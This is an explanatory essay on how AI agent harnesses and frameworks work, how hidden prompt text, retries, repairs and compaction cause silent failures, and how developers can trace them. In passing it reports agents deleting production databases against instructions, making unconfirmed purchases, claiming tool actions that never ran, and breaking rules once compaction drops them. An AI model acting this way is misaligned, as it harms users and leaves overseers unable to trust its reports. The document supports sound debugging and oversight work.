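# Designing reliable, transparent and controllable AI agent tools, and the errors that hidden framework layers cause

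## What an agentic tool consists of and who needs to see inside it

An agentic AI tool is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model may request a file, a database query, an email or the deletion of a record, and it receives the result before choosing the next action. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI work this way, and so do general assistants that file expenses or sort an inbox. An agent's mistake may therefore change a database before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it.

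Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs the process and picks its tools as it goes. The programmer Simon Willison, in a commentary of the same title, welcomed this definition of an agent because most people who use the word assume that everyone else means the same thing by it. In the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) explains that the developer of a workflow writes the sequence of steps, while the developer of an agent writes the conditions under which the model may choose its own steps. Many production systems combine the two, with an agent working inside one step of a fixed sequence.

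### The agent loop

A language model can only take in and return text, so the code around it, called the harness, runs any operations. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness first assembles the context, meaning everything it will send to the model in one call. The user's message comes last, after the general instructions, a description of each tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from configuration files, and a few lines about the machine. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given inputs. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the result to the context and calls the model again.

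The model keeps nothing between calls. GitHub's *The agent loop*, in the Copilot CLI documentation, describes each pass through the loop as exactly one model call, which receives the whole history of messages, tool calls and results. The context therefore grows at every step. When it nears the model's limit, the harness shortens it, usually by replacing older steps with a summary. Developers call this compaction.

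Normally the loop ends when the model returns text with no tool call, but developers can set other stopping conditions. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a library that exposes the loop inside Claude Code, describes a session in which an agent repairs failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports. The session takes four turns, three with tool calls and one with only text, and a cap of two turns would have ended it before the edit. A spending cap is less exact because the software checks it after each response arrives. The total can exceed the cap by up to the cost of that response, plus whatever any subagents (helper agents started by the main agent) spend before they stop. Developers can also attach a hook, which is their own code that runs before a tool call and can block it.

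### Framework, runtime and harness

Few developers write all of this from scratch, and the names for what they use instead are confusing. In *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, Harrison Chase (2025) tried to clarify them using three products from the company LangChain.

| Term | What it gives the developer | Chase's example |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Abstractions, meaning simplified interfaces that stand in for more detailed code, and a standard way to build | LangChain |
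| Runtime | Infrastructure for running agents in production, such as saved state, human approval steps and execution that survives a crash | LangGraph |
| Harness | A ready-made agent with default prompts, planning tools, file access and set ways of handling tool calls | DeepAgents |

DeepAgents is built on LangChain, which since version 1.0 has been built on LangGraph. Chase admits that the distinctions are blurry and that LangGraph is probably both a runtime and a framework.

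Definitions of "harness" have continued to differ. Five months later, on the same company's blog, Trivedy's *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) defined the harness as everything except the model. Arize's *What is an agent harness?*, from a company that sells monitoring software for agents, rejects that definition as a way of relabelling older frameworks. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness, which runs the loop, from the "scaffolding" of prompts and tool descriptions that the model works from. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails, and lists tools and environment as separate components.

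This matters when something breaks. If a prompt leaves out a fact the model needed, Trivedy would call that a harness fault and Hugging Face would call it a scaffolding fault. For tracing errors, it is most useful to define the harness by its function, as whatever code builds the context, reads the model's output, runs the tool calls and repeats the loop. A framework is then a reusable library that a developer may use to build that code.

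### Forty live discount codes

Suppose a shop in Los Angeles asks an agent to remove the expired discount codes from its database at five in the afternoon on 30 November 2026. The shop has 160 codes that expired weeks ago and 40 for a sale that runs until 23:59 tonight. The table stores expiry times in local time without recording the time zone. The database server's clock runs on UTC, eight hours ahead, so it already reads 01:00 on 1 December.

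1. **The harness builds the context.** It holds the shopkeeper's request, the general instructions and the descriptions of two database tools. Nothing in it gives the time zone of the expiry times. A developer who reads the full context could notice the gap. The shopkeeper never sees this text.
2. **The model requests the table's structure.** The harness returns a column called "expires_at" that holds a date and time with no zone. A developer reading the trace, the ordered record of inputs, outputs and tool results, could notice it here too.
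3. **The model requests every code whose expiry time is earlier than the server's current time.** The harness returns 200 rows. The developer could spot a local time set against a UTC clock. The shopkeeper could spot the names of tonight's sale codes, if the screen shows the rows.
4. **The model requests the deletion of those 200 rows.** If the harness asks for approval, this is the shopkeeper's last chance to prevent the damage. A list of codes with their expiry times would give the mistake away, and a bare count of rows would not.
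5. **The harness runs the deletion and appends the result.** The result reads "200 rows deleted", with no error.
6. **The model returns a message with no tool call, and the loop ends.** The message reports the removal of 200 expired codes. The shopkeeper may learn otherwise when customers complain at the checkout, and the developer may find out by comparing the table with a backup.

Every component worked as designed. A turn limit would not have helped, since the whole job takes four model calls. Extra information from the harness might have helped, but only if it included the missing fact, which was the time zone the expiry column uses. The description of the machine that Bolin prints gives only the working directory and the type of command shell. Arize describes harnesses that add the date, but the date doesn't show which time zone the column uses.

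Silent errors, where the result is wrong but no warning appears, are common in practice. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 255 bug reports from four agent projects, all describing failures that appeared only when the model gave a particular kind of response. Of these, 108 were silent errors and 71 were crashes. The evidence was often in the tool log or the changed files, while the agent's final answer looked fine.

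A workflow's developer could have written the same faulty comparison into its query, and the workflow would have deleted the same 40 codes. But a colleague could have read that query before the first run, and it would have been the same every night. The agent writes its query during the run, so no one can review it until the model has produced it.

### What the developer needs and what the user needs

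The developer needs to know the exact instructions, tool descriptions and results that reached the model, parts of which a framework may hide. The shopkeeper needs to know what the agent is about to do to their shop and have a way to change it, but has little use for the developer's details. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a technical guide from 2026, lists questions of this sort: what the agent is doing now, why, with which tools and inputs, where the user should step in, and whether the user can undo the result.

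Liu's eight-layer model of the harness puts these needs in separate layers. One layer covers the information that enters the language model at each call. Another covers how people start, observe, interrupt and resume the agent. Improving one doesn't improve the other, so a developer can have perfect traces while the shopkeeper sees only a loading icon.

Often one person has both roles, as when a programmer uses a coding agent on their own project. Technical skill does not ensure that they can see what the agent is doing. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, six interviewees considered agents not transparent, three partly or conditionally transparent, and four transparent. In the study's survey, 47.7% of respondents wanted more transparency about what the agent does. Participants asked for a record of past actions and clearer ways to set limits. One interviewee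 asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another participant wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools so that they would not need constant watching.

### Reliability, transparency and user control

All three words turn up in product announcements, where they mean very little. Each can have a meaning that somebody could test.

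**Reliability** means getting the right result across repeated runs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes a strict measure, which is how often all k runs of the same task succeed. A run succeeds only if it leaves the correct stored state and no side effects. For the shop, that means the 160 dead codes are gone and every other row is still there. The agent's closing message does not count as evidence. If each run succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, five runs all succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

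In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" differently and keep it separate from accuracy. They ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored the consistency of each task's outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Outcome consistency was low across all the models. But five failures out of five also score 1, because the outcome is the same each time. An agent that deleted the 40 live codes on every run would therefore score 1, so the shop also needs the count of successes.

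Repeating a test can also miss a mistake that occurs only under certain conditions. With a server clock eight hours ahead, the faulty comparison mishandles tonight's codes only between 15:59 and 23:59 local time, a third of the day. Five test runs in the morning would all succeed, and five at random hours would all succeed with probability (2/3)⁵, about 13%. A reliability test therefore has to vary the conditions too. Rabanser and colleagues varied date formats, field orders and parameter names. Most models still performed well, but these changes covered only some of the conditions agents encounter in real use, and reformatting a date is a milder test than leaving out its time zone.

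**Transparency** means that a person can find out what happened and why. A tool passes this test if someone reading the record of a run can tell which rows the agent deleted, what comparison it used to select them and which clock that comparison relied on. The "why" should come from the recorded inputs and tool results. Pan and colleagues warn that a model's fluent account of its reasoning can be made up after the fact, and that a correct answer can follow an invalid argument. The developer and the shopkeeper may need different displays of the same record, and a tool can be transparent to only one of them.

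**User control** means that a person's decision changes what the software executes. A developer can test this by making the decision both ways and checking the database. If the shopkeeper refuses the deletion, all 200 rows should remain, and if they strike the 40 sale codes from the list, only the other 160 should be deleted. Telling the agent what not to do gives weaker control. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and another in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A hook can block a tool call, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the model then receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. If the agent also has a command shell, it might delete the same rows that way,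 so the test must cover the final state of the database as well as the blocked call.

A tool can have any one of these properties and lack the others. A clean-up job that gets the codes right every night but keeps no log and can't be stopped is reliable, but neither transparent nor controllable. A live display of every query makes the job transparent, but the shopkeeper can't stop a deletion that follows within a second. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, lists limited visibility and insufficient control as separate problems. It cites a coding agent in the editor Cursor that deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Even with a complete display, a person would have little chance of stopping the agent in that time.

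A prompt that reads "Allow the database tool to run?" gives the shopkeeper control without transparency. They decide whether the tool runs but have no grounds for choosing. The harm depends on how often the agent is wrong and whether anyone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that people may be able to live with unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant, but not from an agent that runs unattended. The assistant is tolerable because a person reviews its output first, and in the shop that review is useful only if the person can see the 40 codes.

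## How framework layers hide what the model receives and does

A developer who wants to know why the agent deleted 40 live discount codes has to start with the text that reached the model. If they built the agent on a framework, they probably did not write all of that text and may never have seen it. Anthropic warns that frameworks often put extra layers over prompts and responses, which makes agents harder to debug. It also says that wrong assumptions about the underlying code are "a common source of customer error". Anthropic gives no count of such errors, and it sells the direct model access it recommends starting with, but some framework makers have published a similar warning about their own products.

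### Prompt text the developer did not write

Developers using the CrewAI framework describe an agent by filling in its role, goal and backstory. The framework builds a prompt from these fields and adds its own instructions. CrewAI's documentation page *Customizing Prompts* has a warning headed "Production Transparency Issue" and lists some of the added text. An agent without tools receives the sentence "I MUST use these formats, my job depends on it!" An agent with tools receives a template for setting out its thought, its action and the action's input. CrewAI acknowledges that these defaults can interfere with the needs of a particular field, and it offers ways to override them. But in a thread on the company's forum, *CrewAI Slices, Prompts and Control*, a developer replaced the default pieces with the shortest ones they could manage and still found extra text in the final messages.

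A developer can usually ignore such internals in an ordinary library. For example, sorting functions that meet the same specification return the same list. But a model responds to the wording of its prompt, so two prompts built from the same three fields can lead it to take different actions. The wording is part of the program, but the field name "backstory" doesn't suggest that a line about losing one's job will follow.

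Many additions are probably harmless. The blogger nikkie-ftnext logged a request from Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and found the developer's description of a video-making agent followed by "You are an agent. Your internal name is" and the name. Other additions contradict the developer's instructions. *Modifying system prompts*, a page in Anthropic's current Agent SDK documentation, gives the example of a developer who wants commit messages, the notes that accompany saved changes to code, with nothing added at the end. The SDK still adds an instruction to end each one with a line crediting a co-author. The SDK also inserts "system reminders" during a session, such as a note that a file has changed, but leaves them out of the messages it returns to the developer's program. A developer who logs every returned message therefore still has an incomplete record.

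Added text can also determine how often an agent asks for help. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, includes a ready-made agent. According to the institute's *Deep Agent*, the default prompt tells this agent to use reasonable defaults and not ask clarifying questions about every detail. The institute chose this because nobody is there to answer during an automated test. In the shop, the same instruction could make the original mistake more likely, because the agent needed to ask which time zone the expiry column used, and the server's clock looks like a reasonable default.

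Dropping the framework does not remove all hidden text. In August 2025 Willison called OpenAI's GPT-5 directly, with no instructions of his own, and asked for the date. It answered correctly. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the correct date in French. OpenAI was evidently supplying text that Willison could not see or replace.

Hidden prompts complicate comparisons between models. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) found a hidden system prompt in Google's coding agent Antigravity, and warns that researchers who test two models through two tools may be comparing two hidden prompts as much as two models. The same problem can arise within a single framework. In Deep Agents, LangChain attaches a "profile" to some models, which can add a passage to the system prompt and rewrite the tool descriptions,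 so a developer who changes only the model's name may also change the prompt.

### Extra model calls and retries

A framework can hide entire calls to the model as well as the wording of prompts. For *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt*, Husain (2024) used a proxy to record what several popular libraries sent to OpenAI's API. Most of the examples came from the libraries' own introductory material.

| Library and task | Model calls | What the calls did |
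|---|---|---|
| Guardrails: suggest a pet and a name for it | 2 | Asked for an answer in JSON, a text format for structured data, then asked the model to repair the broken JSON it had returned |
| guidance: plan how to read more books | 7 | Asked for one idea five times, compared the ideas, then wrote the plan |
| LangChain's SmartLLMChain: measure six litres with two jugs | 4 | Made two attempts, criticised them, then wrote a final answer |
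| Instructor: extract a name and an age from a sentence | 1 | Sent the sentence unchanged with a description of the two fields |
| Instructor: validate an answer | 3 | Used a checking prompt supplied by the library to reach a valid answer |

The extra calls did not produce better answers. Four of guidance's five ideas amounted to setting aside time to read. Each call was independent, so the model did not receive the ideas it had already given. Husain expected a single request for five ideas to produce more variety. He did not blame the library for hiding the five calls, since the example's code shows them clearly.

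SmartLLMChain was an experimental feature, and Husain noted that LangChain's core library did not generally hide prompts. SmartLLMChain's prompt for the criticism step contained the misspelling "Let'w work this out", which made him doubt that anyone had tested or optimised it. Filling the 6-litre jug solves the problem, but after four calls the answer still began by filling the 12-litre jug.

Instructor's basic call shows that an abstraction need not hide anything. The developer defined a record with two fields, and the library translated it into the function description that Husain would have written by hand. He called this a "zero-cost abstraction". The same library needed three calls when it generated prompts for the developer. These examples use old versions, mostly run on GPT-3.5, and current releases may behave differently, but the distinction between translating what a developer wrote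 and generating text for them still applies.

Automatic retries also hide calls, and they can hide a decline in quality. Suppose a framework retries up to twice when the model returns malformed output. If 20% of attempts fail, independently of each other, the developer sees an error in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of requests and pays for an average of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 calls per request. If a model update then raises the failure rate to 40%, visible errors rise to 6.4% and the average to 1.56 calls. A developer who counts only visible errors would believe that the model gets the format right more than 90% of the time, even though 40% of its attempts fail.

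LangChain automatically repeats model calls after temporary API failures, which carries little risk. Repeating a tool call is riskier because the first call may have succeeded. If a refund went through but its confirmation got lost, a second attempt may pay the customer twice.

### Parsing and repair

Code usually parses the model's output, and sometimes repairs it, before the developer's program receives it. In Husain's Guardrails example, the model's first answer broke off before the closing quotation mark and bracket. Guardrails then sent the model a repair prompt containing the fragment and an instruction to enter "null" wherever it was unsure.

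Repairing cut-off output does no harm when only two punctuation marks are missing. But if the shop's agent returns its 200 codes for review and the output breaks off after 150, a repair that only closes the bracket produces a valid list of 150 codes. The list looks complete, so the shopkeeper doesn't review the last 50 codes. A crash would have been more useful because it would have alerted the shopkeeper to the problem.

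Deep Agents includes some repairs even when the developer supplies only a model. One component fixes unfinished or malformed tool calls in the message history. Another replaces images and other content that the model cannot accept with a text placeholder. A developer who sends a screenshot to a text-only model may therefore get an answer based on the placeholder and blame the model for misreading the screenshot.

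Translation between message formats can also fail. Vercel's AI SDK converts several model providers' message formats into a common one. In *Agent Design Is Still Hard*, the programmer Ronacher (2025) reported that when his team's agent used Anthropic's web search tool through this SDK, the tool, which runs on Anthropic's servers, "routinely destroys the message history". The team had not fully worked out why. Anthropic's own SDK gave them much clearer error messages, and Ronacher wrote that they would not choose Vercel's SDK again. This is one team's experience from a year ago, and he invited readers to tell him if he was wrong.

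### What stays in the context

Every harness has a rule for which earlier messages go into the next call, and the developer may not know what it is. Google's ADK includes the whole conversation by default. When one agent summarises a text and another translates the summary, the translator can receive the summary twice, once in its instructions and once in the history. The forum thread *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output* offers a workaround, a short function that empties the history before the request is sent.

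Missing text can change what the agent does, while duplicated text mostly wastes money. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models, each in five harnesses, on 156 cases involving banking conduct rules. In a harness with a reviewer step, qwen3.8-flash-next got 93.6% of cases right (10 failures), compared with 82.1% (28 failures) in one where it could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. The search version also did significantly worse than a simple pipeline. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the choice of harness made no detectable difference.

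Compaction removes more, often without the user noticing. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied it in the open-source coding agent OpenCode. In one group of tasks, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules that appeared only in the first message: no copying, no internet access and an original implementation. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

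A developer who watched only the test scores could easily have missed this. Among the models that regularly needed compaction, the two with the largest context windows scored about the same whether it came early or late. The agent could reread its own files to check its progress, but the rules were not saved on disk. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the users' feature requirements, 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone, the category that includes "Don't touch tonight's sale codes". Language models did the labelling, and the first judge model put the overall loss at 19%, while a second put it at 24.5%.

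The study did not show that losing a rule leads an agent to break it, because the cheating in the program-building runs began before the first compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested that link directly with seven models. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a stretch of harmless work, then a request that broke the rule. No model complied with the request while the rule was still in the context. After one compaction, the models complied in 30% of runs. Chen also edited a summary for one model by hand. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it, and never when the rule was restored.

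Chen used very short summaries and ended every test with a forbidden request, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The most useful result for developers is that the effect of compaction depended on where the rule was. In a smaller test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result. It did not raise them when the rule was in the system message, which the harness kept intact. Developers can therefore prevent much of this increase if they know which parts of the context the framework summarises.

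### Default settings

A framework's defaults apply when the developer writes nothing, so they don't appear in the developer's code. For example, a developer who sets no system prompt in Anthropic's Agent SDK gets a minimal one that covers tool calls but omits the security and safety instructions in Claude Code's prompt. Someone who moves a working agent from the Claude Code command line to the SDK, and changes nothing else, loses those instructions.

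By default, the SDK records the system prompt when a session starts and normally reuses it until the next compaction. If a developer corrects the prompt, resumes the failed session and sees the same failure, they may conclude that the correction was wrong, even though the model never received it.

The reference page for LangChain's *create_deep_agent*, the function that builds a Deep Agents agent, lists several defaults that affect safety. The function checks each file call against the developer's permission rules in order and allows it if no rule matches. A rule with a mistyped folder name would therefore protect nothing. Helper agents inherit the main agent's rules, but any rules a developer gives a helper replace all the inherited ones, so adding one restriction can remove several others. LangChain documents these defaults, but a colleague who reads only the code that calls the function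 would not see them.

### How an agent class accumulates parameters

*How to think about agent frameworks* (Chase, 2025) describes how frameworks gradually become complicated. A framework begins with an agent class, a ready-made component that takes a prompt, a model and some tools. The maintainers keep adding parameters until a long list of them controls many behaviours inside the class. A developer who wants to see what is happening, or to change the logic, then has to edit the source code.

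Chase objects that such a class makes it very hard to control exactly what goes into the model at each step. In his experience, agents very often fail because the context was wrong or incomplete rather than because the model was too weak, though he gives no figures. He admits that LangChain's original chains and agents had this fault, and writes that the company learned it "the hard way". He was also defending LangGraph, his company's lower-level product, against criticism from OpenAI. He recommends keeping the convenient class but building it on a lower-level framework that developers can use directly when they outgrow the class.

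LangChain's `create_deep_agent` now takes 18 parameters, all optional. Even with only two settings each, they would allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Some parameters also overlap. For example, `permissions` and `interrupt_on` can both make the agent pause for approval, and if both cover the same tool, the entry in `interrupt_on` takes precedence.

The function improves on the class that Chase criticised. Developers can replace many of its built-in components by name without editing the source, and LangChain publishes the order in which the components run. It also adds no base prompt unless the chosen model's profile contains one. However, the documentation is unclear about permission rules. According to LangChain's guide, a replacement for the file-handling component does not inherit the agent's rules, but according to the reference page, it does if it has none of its own. The two pages may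 describe different versions. A developer who needs to know whether their restrictions still apply has to run a test or read the source, which Chase wanted developers to be able to avoid.

### Leaky abstractions, and where the comparison fails

Programmers had this complaint long before language models. In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), Joel Spolsky proposed that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." One of his examples is TCP, a protocol that makes an unreliable network look reliable to programs by resending lost data, but can't help if the network cable is severed. Another is the database language SQL. Programmers use it to describe the result they want, and the database decides how to get it. Even so, one query can run thousands of times slower than a logically equivalent one. Spolsky concluded that programmers can deal with leaks only by learning how the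 underlying layer works, so abstractions speed up their work without reducing the time they spend learning.

Spolsky's law of leaky abstractions fits Ronacher's broken message history well, and Anthropic's advice to understand the underlying code is essentially Spolsky's remedy. The law fits hidden prompt text less well, because the problems in Spolsky's examples mostly start in the layer below the abstraction, while an agent framework can cause problems itself. If the framework inserts a sentence into the prompt, the result can change even when the network and the model work perfectly. A change in wording may even affect which rows an agent deletes, while the two SQL queries in Spolsky's example return the same rows and differ only in speed.

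Learning the lower layer also helps less with a language model than with ordinary software. A programmer who studies how a database plans queries can work out why one is slow. Someone who finds CrewAI's "my job depends on it!" in a request cannot deduce what the agent will do differently because of it. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) points out that code has well-defined meanings and typically gives the same output each time, while natural language is ambiguous, depends on context and has no universal standard of correctness. Developers interviewed for *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) called their prompts "finicky" and "fragile".

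The usual size of such effects is hard to estimate because most measurements compare whole harnesses. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model in two harnesses on the same 570 cases, three times each, and counted a case as a success if at least two runs succeeded. The harnesses disagreed on 134 cases. One harness alone succeeded on 75 of these and the other on 59, so their overall scores differ by only 16 cases and hide most of the disagreement. Some of the disagreement must be chance, since rerunning a single harness would also change some results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) set out to compare harness changes with plain reruns. It found that harnesses affect success rates only in particular harness-model pairings, and that the direction of the effect changes with the model.

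To measure the effect of a sentence that a framework adds to the prompt, a developer has to find the sentence, then run the agent with and without it. If the sentence lowers the success rate from 90% to 85%, a standard test at the 5% significance level needs about 690 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. For a drop from 90% to 80%, the test needs about 200 runs of each version.

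## Finding the cause when an agent fails without an error message

A programmer usually starts debugging from an error message, which points to the code that failed. The shop's developer has only a log of 200 deleted rows and a customer's complaint. They have to reconstruct what the model received at each step to work out what led to the wrong query. Published bug reports give some idea of what to look for.

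### What people report when agents fail

Chen and colleagues took their 255 reports from the public issue trackers of OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They began with all 32,373 issues opened by April 2026. Automatic filters removed feature requests, questions, installation problems and reports with too little discussion to analyse, which left 3,037. Two of the researchers then spent about 150 hours each reading these. They kept a report only if the failure depended on both a particular response from the model and harness code that mishandled it. The 255 they kept were 8.4% of those they read.

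Besides the 108 silent errors and 71 crashes, there were 34 reports of an error message in place of an answer, 33 of an agent that repeated the same action, and nine of an agent that stopped responding. The mix varied by project. Silent errors made up 56 of Codex's 82 reports and crashes only two, while 37 of LangChain's 47 reports were crashes. Developers connect many models to LangChain, and its parsers could not read some of the models' replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that Codex avoids this problem partly because OpenAI designs the harness and the models around similar formats.

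In one silent error, Codex edited several files in a Java project, and then the harness compacted the context into a summary that left out the edits. The agent wrote a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. The user had to compare the chat history with the files to discover that the agent had lost track of its earlier work. In another silent error, an agent reported that it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

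Chen and colleagues sorted the model behaviours that triggered the failures into eight groups. The table's last two columns count the reports in which developers merged a change to the harness and the reports in which they attributed the problem to the model.

| What the model did | Reports | Most common symptom | Harness changed | Model blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | Silent error (54) | 11 | 22 |
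| Gave a tool an unexpected value | 62 | Crash (19), retry loop (19) | 22 | 5 |
| Replied in a format the parser did not accept | 49 | Crash (21) | 18 | 5 |
| Took a valid action that the harness could not complete or recover from | 23 | Crash (13) | 2 | 0 |
| Made a false claim about what it had done or seen | 20 | Silent error (18) | 1 | 5 |
| Returned an empty response | 12 | Error message shown (5) | 1 | 1 |
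| Filled the context with too much text | 11 | Crash (6) | 2 | 1 |
| Used the name of a tool or input that did not exist | 11 | Crash (6) | 5 | 0 |

When a model ignores an instruction or makes a false claim, its output is usually fluent, well-formed text, so nothing in the harness rejects it. Malformed tool calls cause different symptoms in different harnesses. When a model gave a tool an unexpected value, LangChain usually crashed. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model, which tried again and sometimes got stuck in a loop. CrewAI often showed the raw error to the user. So a developer who sees a retry loop in one tool and a crash in another may be looking at the same model behaviour.

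*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,669 bug reports from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, and sampled 250 from each framework except MetaGPT, which had too few. In the sample, 76% of reports described incorrect functionality and 5.5% described crashes. In earlier work on deep-learning frameworks, the libraries used to build and train neural networks, crashes accounted for 51.4%. API-related causes made up 25.6% of the agent sample, comprising 13.6% in which a developer had used the framework's functions wrongly and 12% in which a new version had changed how those functions worked.

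Zhu and colleagues define incorrect functionality as any observable difference between what the framework should do and what it does. This can include failures with an error message, so the 76% figure is not a count of silent errors. The study does support checking the framework's version and settings early, since wrong settings caused another 18.9% of the sampled bugs.

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in agents themselves, rather than in the frameworks. Crashes made up 60.6% of the bugs from the question site Stack Overflow and 47% of those from GitHub. Only 1.6% and 5.6% were "silent fails", but Islam and colleagues counted wrong answers separately, at 16.6% and 14.9%. The sources probably also explain much of the difference, because people often go to Stack Overflow while they are first building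 something, with an error message to paste into their question.

None of these studies shows whether frameworks make errors more common. That would require failure rates for similar agents built with and without a framework, and issue trackers don't record how many runs succeeded. They also miss errors that nobody notices. If users had reported 90% of crashes but only 30% of silent errors, Chen and colleagues' 71 crashes and 108 silent errors would represent about 79 and 360 actual cases. The true reporting rates are unknown, so the reported errors are best used as a list of things to check.

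### Capturing the raw request

The developer first needs the exact text that the model received. A logging proxy, which Husain used to expose hidden prompts, is the most direct way to get it. The developer sets the harness to send requests to the proxy's address instead of the model provider's. The proxy saves each request, forwards it, and saves the reply. Because the proxy sits between the framework and the provider, it captures everything the framework added. It does not capture text that the provider adds on its own servers, such as the date that OpenAI supplied to GPT-5.

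Tracing records more of the run. The developer adds code to the harness that writes a record, called a span, for each operation, such as a model call or a tool call. The spans show the order and duration of the operations. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has defined standard names for the fields in spans so that different monitoring products can read them.

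A default trace would be little help to the shop. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against recording instructions, messages or model outputs by default, because they are often large and may contain private data. Recording the inputs and results of tool calls is also optional. The developer would see four model calls and three tool calls, with timings and token counts, and no errors. The trace would omit the query, the 200 rows and the description of the "expires_at" column.

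The default fields can still reveal some faults. One gives the reason the model stopped writing, so it could show that a list that should have had 200 codes ended at 150 because the model reached its length limit. Another gives the name of the model that answered, which may differ from the one the developer requested.

Developers have to turn on content recording before a failure, since they cannot recover the text of an unrecorded request. OpenTelemetry suggests storing the text inside the trace during testing. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace. Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of traces to save money, but OpenTelemetry's design allows the separate storage to receive the text of every call, including calls whose traces the system discards.

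The standard is unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Field names will probably change, so developers should check their trace viewer for empty columns after an upgrade. Tracing can also cause failures. Of the bugs that Zhu and colleagues sampled, 3.8% involved monitoring or tracing code that failed or disrupted the run.

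At least one trace is worth comparing with the proxy's copy of the same request. If the tracing code runs before a framework component that rewrites messages, the trace will contain the messages as they were before the rewrite.

### Finding the first step where the context was wrong

The most visible mistake often comes late in a run. In the shop example, the deletion did the damage, but the agent had already chosen the wrong rows in the previous step. A developer who started at the end would investigate the deletion tool, which worked correctly. By reading from the beginning instead, the developer can check at each step whether a careful person, given only the text the agent had, could have chosen the right action.

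Neither the first tool result nor anything else in the context gave a time zone for "expires_at", so nobody could have written a correct query from that text alone. The first wrong action was the query that followed, but the context was already inadequate. Correcting the deletion step would leave the time zone missing, and the same comparison could go wrong in a report or an email to customers.

After a compaction, the developer should compare the summary with the messages it replaced. In the Java project, the first error in the context was in the summary, and every later response followed sensibly from it. If the shopkeeper had written "Don't touch tonight's sale codes" and the agent deleted them anyway, the developer would need to know whether that sentence was still in the context when the agent deleted the codes.

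Reading through a failed run takes time. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave six people with computer science backgrounds two failed runs by a team of five agents. The runs contained 71 and 90 messages, and each run was between 6,000 and 7,500 words long. Participants had 15 minutes per run and spent about ten of them reading before they tried a change. They described the errors equally well whether they used the researchers' debugger, AGDebugger, or a version without its main debugging features.

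### Comparing the agent's claims with the tool log

To check the agent's closing message, the developer lists each action it mentions and looks for the matching tool call and result. This would have exposed the imaginary browser checks at once. Chen and colleagues found a similar case in CrewAI, where an agent returned text that looked like web search results although the search tool had never run. They propose using programs to compare an agent's claims with the record of the run.

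The tool log can be wrong too. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a bug in a code-repair agent whose editing tool reported success without changing the files. If the agent repeated that report, its account would match the log, so the developer also has to check the files or the database.

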